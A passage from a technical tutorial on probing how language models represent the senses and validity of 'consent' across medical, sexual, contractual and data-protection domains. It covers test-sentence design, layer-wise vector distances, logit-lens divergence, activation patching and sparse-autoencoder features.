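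Validity can also correlate with domain. Suppose a researcher takes medical examples from hospital leaflets and sexual examples from crime reports, so that consent is valid in 90% of the medical examples and invalid in 90% of the sexual ones. A probe that detects only the domain would then get 90% of the validity labels right.

### Crossing domain with validity

In a *crossed design*, every domain appears equally often with valid and with invalid consent. Someone who knows only the domain can then do no better than a coin toss at guessing the verdict. Four domains and two verdicts make eight cells, with one sample sentence for each:

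| Domain | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | The surgeon explained the risks, asked to operate and said he would wait, and she gave her consent. | The surgeon explained the risks, asked to operate and said he would shoot, and she gave her consent. |
| Sex | Her husband kissed her, asked to have sex and said he would wait, and she gave her consent. | Her husband kissed her, asked to have sex and said he would shoot, and she gave her consent. |
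| Contracts | The landlord explained the costs, proposed a lease and said he would wait, and she gave her consent. | The landlord explained the costs, proposed a lease and said he would shoot, and she gave her consent. |
| Data protection | The advertiser explained the purpose, requested her data and said he would wait, and she gave her consent. | The advertiser explained the purpose, requested her data and said he would shoot, and she gave her consent. |

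In all eight sentences, "consent" is a noun, the object of "gave", and the eighteenth word. Within a domain, only one word changes, and it comes before "consent". The invalid cases use a threat rather than a lie because courts, philosophers and survey respondents disagree much less about whether threats invalidate consent.

Sentences with the same number of words can still place "consent" at different token positions. For example, a tokenizer might split "advertiser" in two and move "consent" one place to the right. Matching can eliminate many candidate pairs. Scott and colleagues started with 190 pairs for words with unrelated meanings, but only 66 to 86, depending on the model, had the same tokens in the same positions and produced clearly different predictions. For words with related meanings, 25 to 36 of 97 candidates remained.

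The requirement about predictions suits their question of how a model handles a distinction it makes. It would be a mistake in a study of whether a model distinguishes medical from contractual consent at all, because it excludes the sentences where the model fails to distinguish them.

If only one word changes, a probe trained on these eight sentences could succeed by detecting "shoot", so each cell needs many wordings. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), a study of how chatbots write in the voice of an abuser, uses five wordings for each of 320 cells, or 1,600 prompts per model. Its cells combine relationship, type of abuse, consent history and strength of refusal. Fifty wordings for each of the eight consent cells would make 400 sentences. All versions of a base sentence should go into the same set, training or test, because a probe that has seen a near-copy of a test sentence can get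 it right without having learned anything general.

The reason the consent is invalid needs to vary as well. In a second set, the woman could be "rested" in the valid cases and "delirious" in the invalid ones. If a probe trained on threats fails on delirium, it has probably learned to detect threats rather than invalid consent. A surgeon who threatens to shoot is also far less plausible than a violent husband, so the valid and invalid medical sentences differ in plausibility too. More natural examples, such as a surgeon who conceals a risk or a website with a pre-ticked box, would avoid this problem, but each belongs mainly to one domain and would tie the reason for invalidity to the subject matter again.

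### Separating the sense from the topic

The crossed design stops the domain from predicting the verdict, but the medical sentences are still about surgery. One way to estimate the effect of the topic is to replace "consent" with a word whose meaning doesn't change between domains. For example, "She gave her opinion" fits at the end of all eight sentences. If the vectors for "opinion" differ between surgery and leases as much as the vectors for "consent" do, the test gives no evidence that the model represents the senses of "consent" separately.

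It is also possible to keep the setting fixed and change what the person consents to:

- At the clinic, the doctor asked to remove her appendix, and she gave her consent.
- At the clinic, the doctor asked to publish her scans, and she gave her consent.
- At the clinic, the doctor asked to charge a deposit, and she gave her consent.

A researcher can write sentences in which a doctor asks a patient to consent to treatment, to the use of her data or to a payment term. The researcher then writes the same kinds of request for other settings, such as a gym or a school, and checks whether the model's vectors for "consent" group by setting or by kind of consent. Consent to sex is hard to include, because a doctor asking a patient for sex raises questions about his authority over her that the other requests don't.

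Minegishi and colleagues use a comparable control for other ambiguous words. Half of their sentence pairs use a word in two different senses, and half use it in the same sense. For example, "space" counts as having the same sense in "open space in the jungle" and "space between his teeth". Because jungles and teeth are very different topics, a method that finds a difference between these two uses is detecting the topic.

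None of these controls separates sense from topic completely. Consent is medical partly because it concerns an operation, which the sentence has to mention somehow. The controls can show that the difference at "consent" is larger than the topic alone would produce, which is more useful than showing only that the two groups of sentences differ.

### The deciding words have to come first

A left-to-right model can't use later words, so at every layer it has the same vector for "consent" in "She gave her consent after the surgeon explained the risks" and "She gave her consent after the surgeon threatened to shoot". This pair can also be used to test the software. If the measured distance between the two "consent" vectors is larger than rounding error, the code has a mistake.

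It is easy to overlook where the words that decide the sense fall in a test sentence. Scott and colleagues illustrate the pairs for their experiment on swapping vectors between sentences with "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". The deciding words come after "bank", so a left-to-right model has the same vector for "bank" in both sentences, and swapping the two would change nothing.

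The simplest solution is to put the deciding context first, as the eight sample sentences do. If the sentence must keep its natural order, the researcher can measure later, for example at the final period. The model has processed the whole sentence by then, but the period's vector may reflect all of its content, including the threat, rather than whether the consent was valid. Minegishi and colleagues combine each example sentence with its target word in a fixed template and take the target word's vector there. If the template puts the word after the sentence, the word's vector can reflect all of it.

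Another option is to add "Was her consent valid?" and read the vector at the end of the question. This makes the model more likely to represent a verdict, but a verdict that appears only after the question doesn't show that the model computes one whenever it reads about consent.

Some models, such as BERT, use the words on both sides of a token. Marques and colleagues warn against comparing these models directly with left-to-right models. A left-to-right model may separate the senses less clearly just because the word comes early in the sentence, with little context before it.

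### The bridge-form toolkit

In September 2026 Marques and colleagues published the manual for a toolkit that collects sentences from Wikipedia instead of writing them. They call a written word a *bridge form* if it appears unchanged in several subject domains, with a different sense in each. The manual explains the method and reports no findings about any word.

The researcher first assigns a specific Wikipedia category to each domain. For "current", physics gets "Electricity", economics gets "Finance" and geography gets "Physical geography". A broad category like "Geography" would also include economic geography, where "current" may have a financial sense. For "consent", "Law" would be even worse, because it could contain all four senses. The researcher has to choose the categories before seeing any scores, to avoid picking the ones that give the cleanest separation.

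The software downloads the introductions of articles in each category and its direct subcategories, finds the first occurrence of the word in each, and saves its vector at every layer. It then measures separation with the *silhouette coefficient*. For an occurrence $i$:

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max(a(i), b(i))}$$

Here $a(i)$ is the average cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) from $i$ to the other occurrences in its own domain, and $b(i)$ is the average distance to the occurrences in the other domain. Suppose one medical "consent" has an average distance of 0.40 from the other medical ones and 0.55 from the contractual ones. Then

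$$s = \frac{0.55 - 0.40}{0.55} \approx 0.27$$

The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. A value near 0 means the two domains overlap, and a negative value means the occurrence is closer to the other domain than to its own. The toolkit averages $s(i)$ over all occurrences in both domains to get one score per layer. Before the first layer, the score should be close to zero, since every occurrence has the same vocabulary entry.

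With more than two domains, the usual method pools them all and defines $b$ as the average distance to the *nearest* other domain. Marques and colleagues compare domains in pairs instead. The invented distances below show why, for a medical occurrence with $a = 0.40$:

| Other domain | $b$ | $s$ for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Contracts | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Data protection | 0.75 | 0.47 |

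The pooled calculation uses only the smallest $b$ and gives 0.11, which doesn't show how far medical consent is from contracts and data protection. If the researcher left out the sentences about sexual consent, the pooled score would rise to 0.43, even though the medical vectors would be the same. Conversely, a domain that is far from all the others looks unusually distinct. Scoring each pair of domains separately avoids these problems, and four domains need only six scores.

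The toolkit rules out the word itself as the cause of the separation, but not the topic. Articles on contract law are full of contract vocabulary, and that vocabulary alone might well give "consent" a high score. Running the same calculation on a neutral word from the same articles, such as "also", would show how much of the score comes from the topic. The toolkit also has no significance test or minimum sample size. Researchers can add a test by shuffling the domain labels many times and checking how often the shuffled labels give a score as high as the real one.

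A silhouette score between valid and invalid cases needs even more careful interpretation. Cosine distance depends on all the dimensions at once, but the difference between valid and invalid might be encoded in a single direction out of several thousand. The score could then be near zero even if a probe could easily separate the two groups.

### Other sentences worth including

"Consent" can be a noun or a verb, and the proportions may differ between domains. If contracts mostly say that a tenant "shall consent" while medical texts mostly mention "her consent", a difference in grammar will look like a difference in sense. A researcher writing test sentences can use only the noun in one set and only the verb in another. The Wikipedia toolkit searches only for the spelling, so the researcher would have to sort its results by hand or with a grammar tagger.

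Fixed phrases are a bigger problem because they signal the subject matter. "Age of consent" is used almost entirely in one domain, "informed consent" suggests medicine or research, and a "consent banner" belongs to a website. "Informed" also nearly states that the consent was valid. These phrases should have their own group, so the researcher can check whether the result depends on them.

Some test sentences should describe consent without using the word, for example "She told the surgeon to go ahead" or "She ticked the box". If a probe trained on sentences with "consent" also works at the end of these sentences, it detects something about the situation and not just the word. Such sentences matter most for contracts, where "agree" and "accept" are often more natural than "consent".

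Other test sentences should use the word where nobody's consent is in question, such as "The lecture on consent starts at nine" or "Consent has seven letters". A probe that outputs only the probability of "valid" cannot indicate "not applicable". But if it gives the lecture sentence a high probability, it may be detecting only that nothing bad happened.

Refusals belong in a separate group too. In the sentences about threats, someone gives consent but it is invalid, whereas in "She refused her consent" no consent is given. If refusals were in the invalid group, a probe could do fairly well by learning to tell agreement from refusal.

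### Do models judge the cases as people do?

If a probe fails on the data-protection sentences, the model might represent that kind of consent separately, or it might not have learned the rules. Asking the model to judge the cases first helps to distinguish these explanations. Each case should go into a new session, as in Arbel's study, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. The question should also specify which standard applies, because "Did she consent?" and "Was her consent legally valid?" can have different answers when somebody has lied.

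Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, used a design close to the crossed one. They took the stories about careful, thoughtless and incapable people from *Autonomy and the folk concept of valid consent*, collected up to 200 responses per model and compared the average ratings with people's across the nine combinations of person and domain. The models date from 2023, so the results are history rather than a guide to current systems:

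| | Sex | Medicine | Police entry | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.90 | 5.80 | 5.23 | – |
| GPT-4 | 6.12 | 6.05 | 6.47 | 0.58 |
| Gemini Pro | 3.44 | 4.58 | 4.66 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 2.68 | 2.03 | 1.85 | 0.39 |

None of the correlations was significant, which isn't surprising with only nine data points. The confidence interval for GPT-4 runs from −0.14 to 0.90. A clearer difference is that all three models rated a thoughtless person's consent below a careful person's, while people did not. The models' ratings may not measure a single thing, because their answers to the three questions about consent agreed with one another less than people's answers did.

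Arbel's eight models from 2025 are closer to people in some ways. In the reward-points story, they rated how much each lie mattered to the customer, giving 6.41 to the lie about the points and 5.00 to the lie about the product. People gave 6.31 and 5.46. Arbel suggests that safety training may explain the models' very low consent ratings for this story, but calls this speculative. For choosing test sentences, the order of the ratings matters more than how low they are, because a model can have a stricter threshold than people and still rank the cases in the same way.

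Arbel also tested a contract case in which a customer hears that there is no fee, then discovers that the small print allows a charge of $2.99 for every payment. All eight models rated the fee highest on whether a court would enforce it, lower on whether the customer had consented to it, and lowest on fairness. People's ratings followed the same order. On consent, the models' average fell about midway between ordinary respondents and people trained at Harvard and Yale law schools, so even for a single clause, what counts as judging as people do depends on which people are used for comparison.

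Data protection has the least evidence. ARF's *Why synthetic respondents flatten consumer sentiment*, an undated summary from the advertising industry, reports that GPT-4o, an older model, consistently judged data use acceptable only with explicit consent, while people's answers changed with the framing and social context. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) could provide a human baseline. It found that consent significantly changed how appropriate participants considered the sharing of chatbot conversations, and that this effect did not depend on their general attitudes to privacy. Both studies concern whether using the data is acceptable, not whether the consent was valid, so a researcher would have to collect new human ratings for the data-protection sentences.

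Models may also refuse to answer the sexual cases. Claude 2.1 gave no valid answers to the sexual stories in the 2023 study, so Almeida and colleagues dropped the model. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) asked five models from 2025 to rate the moral character of a woman in stories about a party. Three gave no usable score in up to 30 attempts for the version in which a man assaults her without any earlier consent. The study is small and concerns character rather than consent, but it shows how a crossed design can end up with empty cells.

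A refusal doesn't prevent a researcher from reading the vectors, because the model processes the sentence either way. But if a model is more likely to refuse when a story involves sex and a threat, a probe may find a direction for "about to refuse" and the researcher may mistake it for one that represents invalid consent. The researcher can check for this by recording refusals for every cell.

Using a language model to label the test sentences would be cheaper than asking people, but it would partly defeat the purpose of the check. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) warns that a thoughtful person would often dispute models' unaided judgments about privacy. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025), however, compared 13 models with 677 people on 250 texts and found that models approximate the overall human view of how private a text is, though they are less suited to capturing individual differences.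 Neither study is about consent, and disagreement between people is what matters for the cases involving lies.

If the model and the human raters disagree about some sentences, the researcher can train one probe on the human labels and another on the model's answers. The first tests whether the model represents the human standard, even if its answers don't follow it. The second tests for whatever in the model correlates with its answers. For a model that rates nearly all consent as low, as Llama 2 did, the two probes could find quite different directions.

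## Finding the layers where the senses of a word come apart

Qwen2.5-32B produces a vector for "consent" at each of its 64 layers, so a researcher can compare the word's use in a surgery sentence with its use in a lease sentence at any of them. In several models, the vectors for the two meanings of an ambiguous word such as "bank" are furthest apart long before the last layer. The last layer or one near it, which search engines and similar applications usually use, can therefore be a poor choice for such words.

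### Comparing vectors and comparing predictions

The direct method is to calculate the cosine distance between the word's vectors in two sentences at every layer. The distance starts near 0 and grows as attention brings in the context. Averaging over many pairs of sentences gives one curve across the layers.

The other method compares what the model would predict. After the last layer, a model multiplies a token's vector by its *unembedding matrix* $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a *logit*. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The *logit lens*, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this step to an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there:

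$$P_\ell = \text{softmax}(W_U h_\ell)$$

At the token "consent", the logit lens gives probabilities for the word that comes next. The lens can be unreliable in some models because early layers don't have to use the format that $W_U$ decodes.

The usual measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

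Suppose only three words can follow "consent". In a surgery sentence the model gives "to" a probability of 0.6, "for" 0.3 and "by" 0.1. In a website sentence it gives "to" 0.6, "for" 0.1 and "by" 0.3. Then

$$D_{\text{KL}} = 0.6 \ln 1 + 0.3 \ln 3 + 0.1 \ln \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0 + 0.33 - 0.11 = 0.22$$

If the model instead gave "to" a probability of 98% after surgery and "by" a probability of 98% after the website, with 1% for each of the other words, the divergence would be about 4.4. The divergence is 0 when the predictions are identical, and it has no upper limit. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ usually changes the result, although it doesn't in these two examples.

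KL divergence reflects only differences that affect the model's next-word prediction, while cosine distance uses every dimension of the vectors. "She gave her consent" is likely to continue with "to" or a period in all four domains, so the divergence could be small even if the model distinguishes a patient's consent from a tenant's well.

### The distance peaks before the predictions do

Scott and colleagues made both measurements in August 2026 on GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B (a 28-layer model from Meta) and Qwen2.5-32B. For each model, they used about 160 pairs of sentences for unrelated meanings and 90 for related ones. The researchers edited sentences drafted by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept a pair only if the KL divergence between the model's predictions after the word in the two sentences was above 0.5, so they would have dropped the first "consent" example above.

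The table gives their results for words with unrelated meanings. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which they swapped vectors between sentences.

| Model | Layers | Cosine distance | KL divergence | Top-ten overlap after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Early | 0.07 | 2.08 | 0.34 |
| | Middle | 0.22 | 10.70 | 0.79 |
| | Late | 0.17 | 16.45 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Early | 0.48 | 0.14 (rank) | 0.28 |
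| | Middle | 0.55 | 0.46 (rank) | 0.73 |
| | Late | 0.48 | 0.82 (rank) | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Early | 0.38 | 0.14 (rank) | 0.23 |
| | Middle | 0.63 | 0.53 (rank) | 0.66 |
| | Late | 0.42 | 0.89 (rank) | 0.95 |

The distances and divergences for GPT-2 are means, and those for the other two models are medians. Some divergences in the final layers of the larger models were too extreme to average, so the researchers ranked them from 0 to 1.

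In all three models, the distance rises, peaks in the middle layers and then partly falls, while the predictions keep diverging until the end. Qwen has the clearest peak, although its distance rises again to 0.50 in the last layer. Words with related meanings show the same pattern. Their mean distances in GPT-2 are 0.06, 0.19 and 0.15, only slightly lower than for words with unrelated meanings.

These averages locate the peak only roughly. The researchers chose the boundaries between early, middle and late layers after looking at their first curves, and Qwen's middle group is wide, running from layer 15 to layer 48.

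They also tested whether word order could explain the distances. In Llama, they compared the vectors of words such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The median distances were 0.11 in the early layers, 0.22 in the middle and 0.19 in the late layers, far below those for ambiguous words. Changing a word's position or grammatical role is therefore not enough to produce distances of around 0.5.

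However, both control sentences are about a cat and a mouse, while a "bank" pair changes the topic from rivers to money. The control therefore doesn't show how much of the distance comes from the change in topic.

The control distances also rise and then partly fall, dropping about 15% from the middle to the late layers, compared with 12% for the ambiguous words. Since "cat" means the same animal in both sentences, the rise and fall in Llama can't by itself be a sign of ambiguity.

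The sentences create two further problems. Many pairs use the word once as a noun and once as a verb, as in "She broke her arm playing soccer" and "They decided to arm the guards", so part of the distance between the two vectors may reflect grammar. Other pairs include sentences such as "The bank of the river was muddy", where the words that show which sense is meant come after "bank" and so can't affect its vector. These pairs still count toward the average for ambiguous words.

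### Why similar vectors can give different predictions

To test whether the late vectors still affect the model's predictions, Scott and colleagues used *activation patching*, which copies a vector from one run of the model into another. For example, they ran the model on "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". At a chosen layer, they replaced the vector of "bank" in the second sentence with the one from the same layer of the first, then let the remaining layers run as usual. They counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the first sentence.

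The experiment used only pairs with a KL divergence above 1 and an overlap below 40% between their original top ten predictions. The overlaps of 23% to 34% after a swap in the early layers are therefore no higher than some pairs would have without a swap. After a swap in the late layers, about 95% of the top ten predictions match those of the source sentence, whether the meanings are related or unrelated.

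The late-layer figure would be similar for any two sentences with different predictions, even if "bank" meant the same thing in both. A model calculates its prediction for the word after "bank" from the last vector of "bank", so swapping that vector at the final layer has to reproduce the source prediction exactly. A few layers earlier, there is little left that could change it. The middle layers are more informative. A swap there already moves 66% to 79% of the top ten with many layers still to go, so the word's own vector must contain most of what decides the prediction by then.

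The late result does rule out the idea that the model loses the distinction when the vectors move closer together. An example with two-dimensional vectors shows how both can happen at once. In a middle layer, let the two vectors be $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. They are perpendicular, so the distance is 1. Now suppose the later layers add 9 to the first number of both vectors:

$$\cos\big((10, 1), (10, -1)\big) = \frac{100 - 1}{101} \approx 0.98$$

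The distance has fallen to 0.02. But suppose the unembedding matrix gives the first number zero weight, and the score for "to" minus the score for "by" equals four times the second number. The model then gives "to" a probability of 98% in one context and 2% in the other, as it would have in the middle layer. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the large numbers that the vectors share, even if those numbers have no effect on the prediction.

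The length of the vectors matters too. If both double in length, to $(20, 2)$ and $(20, -2)$, the cosine stays the same but the gap between the scores doubles, and the KL divergence rises from about 3.9 to 8.0. Models normally rescale a vector before they apply $W_U$, which limits this effect. Scott and colleagues do not mention the rescaling when they describe their logit lens. If they left it out, part of the increase in KL divergence toward the final layers could come from vectors that grow from layer to layer. This is worth checking because the average in GPT-2 is 16.45, which means that a likely word in one context is typically more than ten million times less likely in the other. The patching results do not depend on the logit lens, so missing rescaling would not affect them.

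In a third experiment, the researchers set one layer's activations to zero and measured how much of the difference between the two contexts remained in later layers. In GPT-2 and Qwen, zeroing an early layer removed essentially all of the distance between the vectors. In Llama, it removed only 4% to 14% of that distance, depending on the layer, but 95% to 100% of the KL divergence between the model's predictions. Scott and colleagues found no architectural reason for this, since Llama and Qwen share several design features that GPT-2 lacks. In a study of "consent", Llama's vectors for two contexts can therefore remain far apart even after the difference between its predictions is nearly gone.

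Scott and colleagues cite 2024 work by Capone and colleagues, who asked chat models to rate how similar two uses of a word were. The ratings agreed moderately with human judgments but correlated only weakly with the distances between the models' own vectors. The gap between vectors and outputs may explain this result. A model could likewise give sensible answers about a patient's and a tenant's consent while its late-layer vectors for the two are nearly the same.

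### Why other studies find different layers

In 2019, the evidence suggested that the senses of a word separate in the upper layers. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) tested GPT-2, BERT and an older model called ELMo by measuring a word's *self-similarity*, the average cosine similarity between its vectors in different sentences. Self-similarity fell from layer to layer in all three models, so the vectors depended increasingly on context. In GPT-2's last layer, the vectors depended on context almost as much as the measure allows.

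This seems to contradict the late fall in distance that Scott and colleagues found in the same model. The likely explanation is *anisotropy*, the crowding of vectors into a narrow cone. If vectors pointed equally in all directions, two random words would have an average similarity of 0. Ethayarajh found an average of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, rising to nearly 1 in layer 12. He therefore subtracted this baseline from the self-similarity at each layer:

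$$\text{SelfSim}^*_\ell(w) = \text{SelfSim}_\ell(w) - \text{Baseline}_\ell$$

If random words have an average similarity of 0.99, even a word with a self-similarity of 0.95 has a corrected value of 0.95 − 0.99 = −0.04, which means its occurrences are less alike than two unrelated words typically are.

Scott and colleagues report distances without this correction. Their distance for GPT-2 falls from 0.22 in layers 4 to 8 to 0.17 in layers 9 to 11. Over roughly the same layers, Ethayarajh found that the distance between random words falls from about 0.4 to almost zero, so relative to random words, the two meanings would be moving apart. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different sentences and software. Scott and colleagues argue that the bias goes the other way, citing a 2024 study by Razzhigaev and colleagues in which the cone was narrowest in the middle layers of left-to-right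 models. That would make the middle peak larger after correction, but it doesn't match what Ethayarajh found in GPT-2.

Ethayarajh also found that the most context-dependent words include "the", "of" and "to", which are hardly ambiguous. He concluded that the variety of contexts a word appears in matters more than its number of meanings. So even after the correction, a large distance between two occurrences of "consent" doesn't show that the model represents two senses.

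Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, deal with this by including pairs of sentences in which the word has the same meaning. They had a language model write ten sentences for each of a word's two unrelated meanings. They then converted cosine similarity into *angular similarity*, which is 90 minus the angle between the vectors in degrees, and subtracted a baseline from random words. Their *disambiguation score*, or D-score, is

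$$D = \text{similarity within a sense} - \text{similarity across senses}$$

Suppose two uses of "bank" to mean a river bank are 40 degrees apart on average, and a river use and a financial use are 55 degrees apart. Their angular similarities are 50 and 35. With a baseline of 20 for both, the corrected values are 30 and 15, so $D = 15$. The baseline affects $D$ only when it differs between the two kinds of pair, so here it cancels out. $D$ depends mostly on the comparison with other sentences that use the same sense.

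Ma and colleagues tested 21 models. These are some of their results for English:

| Model | Layer with the highest D-score | D-score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 9 of 12 | 9.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 of 48 | 15.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 of 28 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 of 28 | 14.0 |
| BERT base | 7 of 12 | 18.5 |
| DeBERTa v3 large | 12 of 24 | 25.3 |

For Llama-3.2-3B, the best layer is just before the group that Scott and colleagues call "middle", which starts at layer 7. For GPT-2 Small, it is just after their middle group, which ends at layer 8. So some of the disagreement is only about which layers to call "early", "middle" and "late". In Llama and Qwen, the D-score still falls after an early peak, even though it corrects for anisotropy. In the GPT-2 family, it keeps rising until the later layers, which suggests that the late fall in GPT-2's uncorrected distances is at least partly due to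 increasing anisotropy.

Architecture also matters. DeBERTa, which like BERT uses the words on both sides of the ambiguous word, has the highest score even though it is far smaller than the Llama and Qwen models. One would expect this if the words that show which sense is meant often come after the ambiguous word.

The models also use their last layers differently. A left-to-right model uses its last vector for "bank" to predict the next word. BERT is trained mostly to fill in hidden words at their own positions, so its late layers still represent the word itself. A 2024 study of Llama 2 by Zhu Liu and three co-authors, as summarized by Marques and colleagues, fits this explanation. It used the Word-in-Context task, in which a model has to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Information about word meaning peaked around layers 6 to 8 of 32, whereas in BERT-like models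 later layers are typically more informative. But GPT-2 XL is also a left-to-right model and has its highest D-score in the last layer, so reading direction can't be the whole explanation.

Another response to these differences is to combine the layers instead of choosing one. Loureiro, Jorge and Camacho-Collados (2022), in *LMMS Reloaded*, compared 14 versions of BERT and related models and found that performance varied with both the layer and the model. They combined information from all layers into one vector for each of the roughly 200,000 word senses in WordNet, a large dictionary database. A program can then identify the sense of a new occurrence of a word by finding the nearest sense vector. Combining layers works well for identifying senses, but it hides where in the network they separate.

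Human judgments provide an independent way to compare layers. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, a 2026 study of ambiguous words, measured at every layer how well the distance between two uses of a word such as "lamb" predicts people's ratings of how related they are. None of the models it tested predicted the ratings better than people agree with one another. The method suits related meanings because researchers don't have to decide whether two uses count as one sense or two. A researcher could collect such ratings for a patient's consent and a tenant's consent and look for the layers that best predict them.

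### Which layer to read for "consent"

A researcher who looks at only one layer may count too few senses of a word or too many. For example, the vectors for "consent" in sentences about surgery and leases might be far apart in layer 25 of Qwen and close together in layer 60. The researcher might then conclude from layer 60 that the model has one sense of "consent", or report two senses from layer 25 when the vectors differ only because one sentence is about a hospital.

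It is safer to measure every layer and repeat the controls at each one: the neutral word "opinion", pairs of random words, and two occurrences of "consent" from the same domain, such as one about cosmetic surgery and one about dentistry.

Six pairs of domains and 64 layers give 384 scores, and the highest will be high partly by chance. To avoid this bias, the researcher can choose the best layer using half of the sentences and report its score on the other half. The best layer may differ between pairs. Data protection might separate from medicine in an early layer because their vocabularies are so different, while medicine and sex, which both involve the body, might separate later or not at all.

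Predictions are harder to use. The next word after "consent" is often the same in every domain, so the KL divergence between the predictions would be low. It would probably be higher one word later, after "consent to", because a surgical sentence is likely to continue with something surgical. But that would happen whether or not the model has a medical sense of "consent". A low divergence wouldn't show that the senses are the same either, because attention at later tokens can still draw on the middle-layer vectors of "consent", which may differ between domains.

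The numbers for "bank" and "mouse" are a poor guide to the size of the difference for "consent". Scott and colleagues' sentence lists do not include "consent". The closest word is "contract", which they use once for a signed agreement and once for metal shrinking in the cold. Even the related meanings in their lists are far apart. For example, a "cookie" is a dessert in one sentence and a file that tracks website users in the other. All four kinds of consent are a person's agreement to something, so I expect smaller distances, and the topic of the sentences could easily account for most of the distance. The senses may also never separate clearly at any layer.

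These measurements don't test how a model represents whether consent is valid, which it might do in different layers and at a different token. For example, the distance between a surgery sentence and a lease sentence could peak at "consent" in layer 20, while a direction for validity appeared only at the final period in layer 40. Scott and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't show whether a probe could identify even the word's sense from a given layer.

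## Reading which sparse features respond to the word

If the vectors for "consent" in a surgery sentence and in a lease sentence have a cosine distance of 0.4, the difference could come from the word's sense, the topic or both. A sparse autoencoder breaks each vector into features that a researcher can examine one by one. The two vectors might share a feature that responds to agreement and differ only in features for hospitals and rent, or they might share almost no features.

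### How a sparse autoencoder encodes and rebuilds a vector

The first half of the network, the *encoder*, turns a representation $h$ into a much longer list of strengths, one for each feature:

$$f(h) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ works like a small probe that measures how far the vector points in one direction. The constants in $b_{\text{enc}}$ move the threshold, and the function ReLU replaces every negative result with 0, which switches that feature off. The second half, the *decoder*, rebuilds the vector from the strengths:

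$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} f(h) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature directions $d_i$. Researchers call the whole set of features a *dictionary*. Training adjusts both matrices to make the following loss as small as possible over millions of vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(h)$$

The first term is the rebuilding error, and the second is a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of strength. Suppose a vector is $(3, 0.4)$, the dictionary has one feature for each of the two numbers, and $\lambda = 1$. With strengths of 3 and 0.4, the error is 0 and the penalty is 3.4, for a total of 3.4. If the encoder leaves the weaker feature off, the error is $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and the penalty is 3, for a total of 3.16. Training therefore favors leaving the weaker feature off. Training also has to hold the lengths of the directions fixed, because otherwise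 the network could double the length of every direction and halve every strength, which would halve the penalty without changing the result.

The penalty also makes the network underestimate the strengths of features it needs. Lowering the first strength from 3 to 2.5 reduces the loss further, to 2.91. Two alternatives to ReLU are designed to avoid this. *TopK* keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to 0, with no penalty. *JumpReLU* sets everything below a positive threshold to 0 and leaves larger values unchanged.

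### Listing the features active on "consent"

A researcher rarely has to train a dictionary. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* is a collection for a Gemma 3 model, and a few lines of code are enough to load one. The dictionaries have from about 16,000 to 1 million features, and Google generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000. With a dictionary loaded, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the test sentences and save the vector of "consent" at the dictionary's layer.
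2. Encode each vector and write down every feature with a strength above 0.
3. For each domain, calculate how often each feature is active and how strong it is on average.
4. Do the same for "opinion" in otherwise identical sentences.

The result might look like this, with invented average strengths:

| Feature | Medicine | Sex | Contracts | Data protection | Also active on "opinion"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
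| A | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 | No |
| B | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| C | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Feature B is probably about hospitals, since it doesn't depend on the word "consent". Feature C may represent a medical sense of the word. Feature A could represent a general concept of consent, but it could also respond to the spelling. If A is active in "Consent has seven letters" and inactive in "She told the surgeon to go ahead", which describes consent without using the word, it tracks the spelling.

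A list like this covers only the sense of the word. To look for features that track whether consent is valid, the researcher has to compare valid and invalid cases within each domain, at a token after the words that make the consent valid or invalid.

### Does the strongest feature change with the meaning?

Minegishi and colleagues built a test called PS-Eval from their 1,112 sentence pairs for ambiguous words such as "space". For each pair, the test compares the strongest feature on the word in the first sentence with the strongest in the second. A good dictionary should give the same feature when the word's meaning is the same and a different one when it changes.

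| | Same meaning (556 pairs) | Different meanings (556 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same strongest feature | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Different strongest feature | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

*Recall* is the share of same-meaning pairs that keep their feature, TP/(TP + FN). *Specificity* is the share of different-meaning pairs that change it, TN/(TN + FP). *Precision* is the share of pairs keeping their feature that have the same meaning, TP/(TP + FP). The *F1 score* is $2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall} / (\text{precision} + \text{recall})$.

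Specificity on its own is a trap. Imagine a dictionary that never repeats a feature. Every different-meaning pair then counts as a success and every same-meaning pair as a failure:

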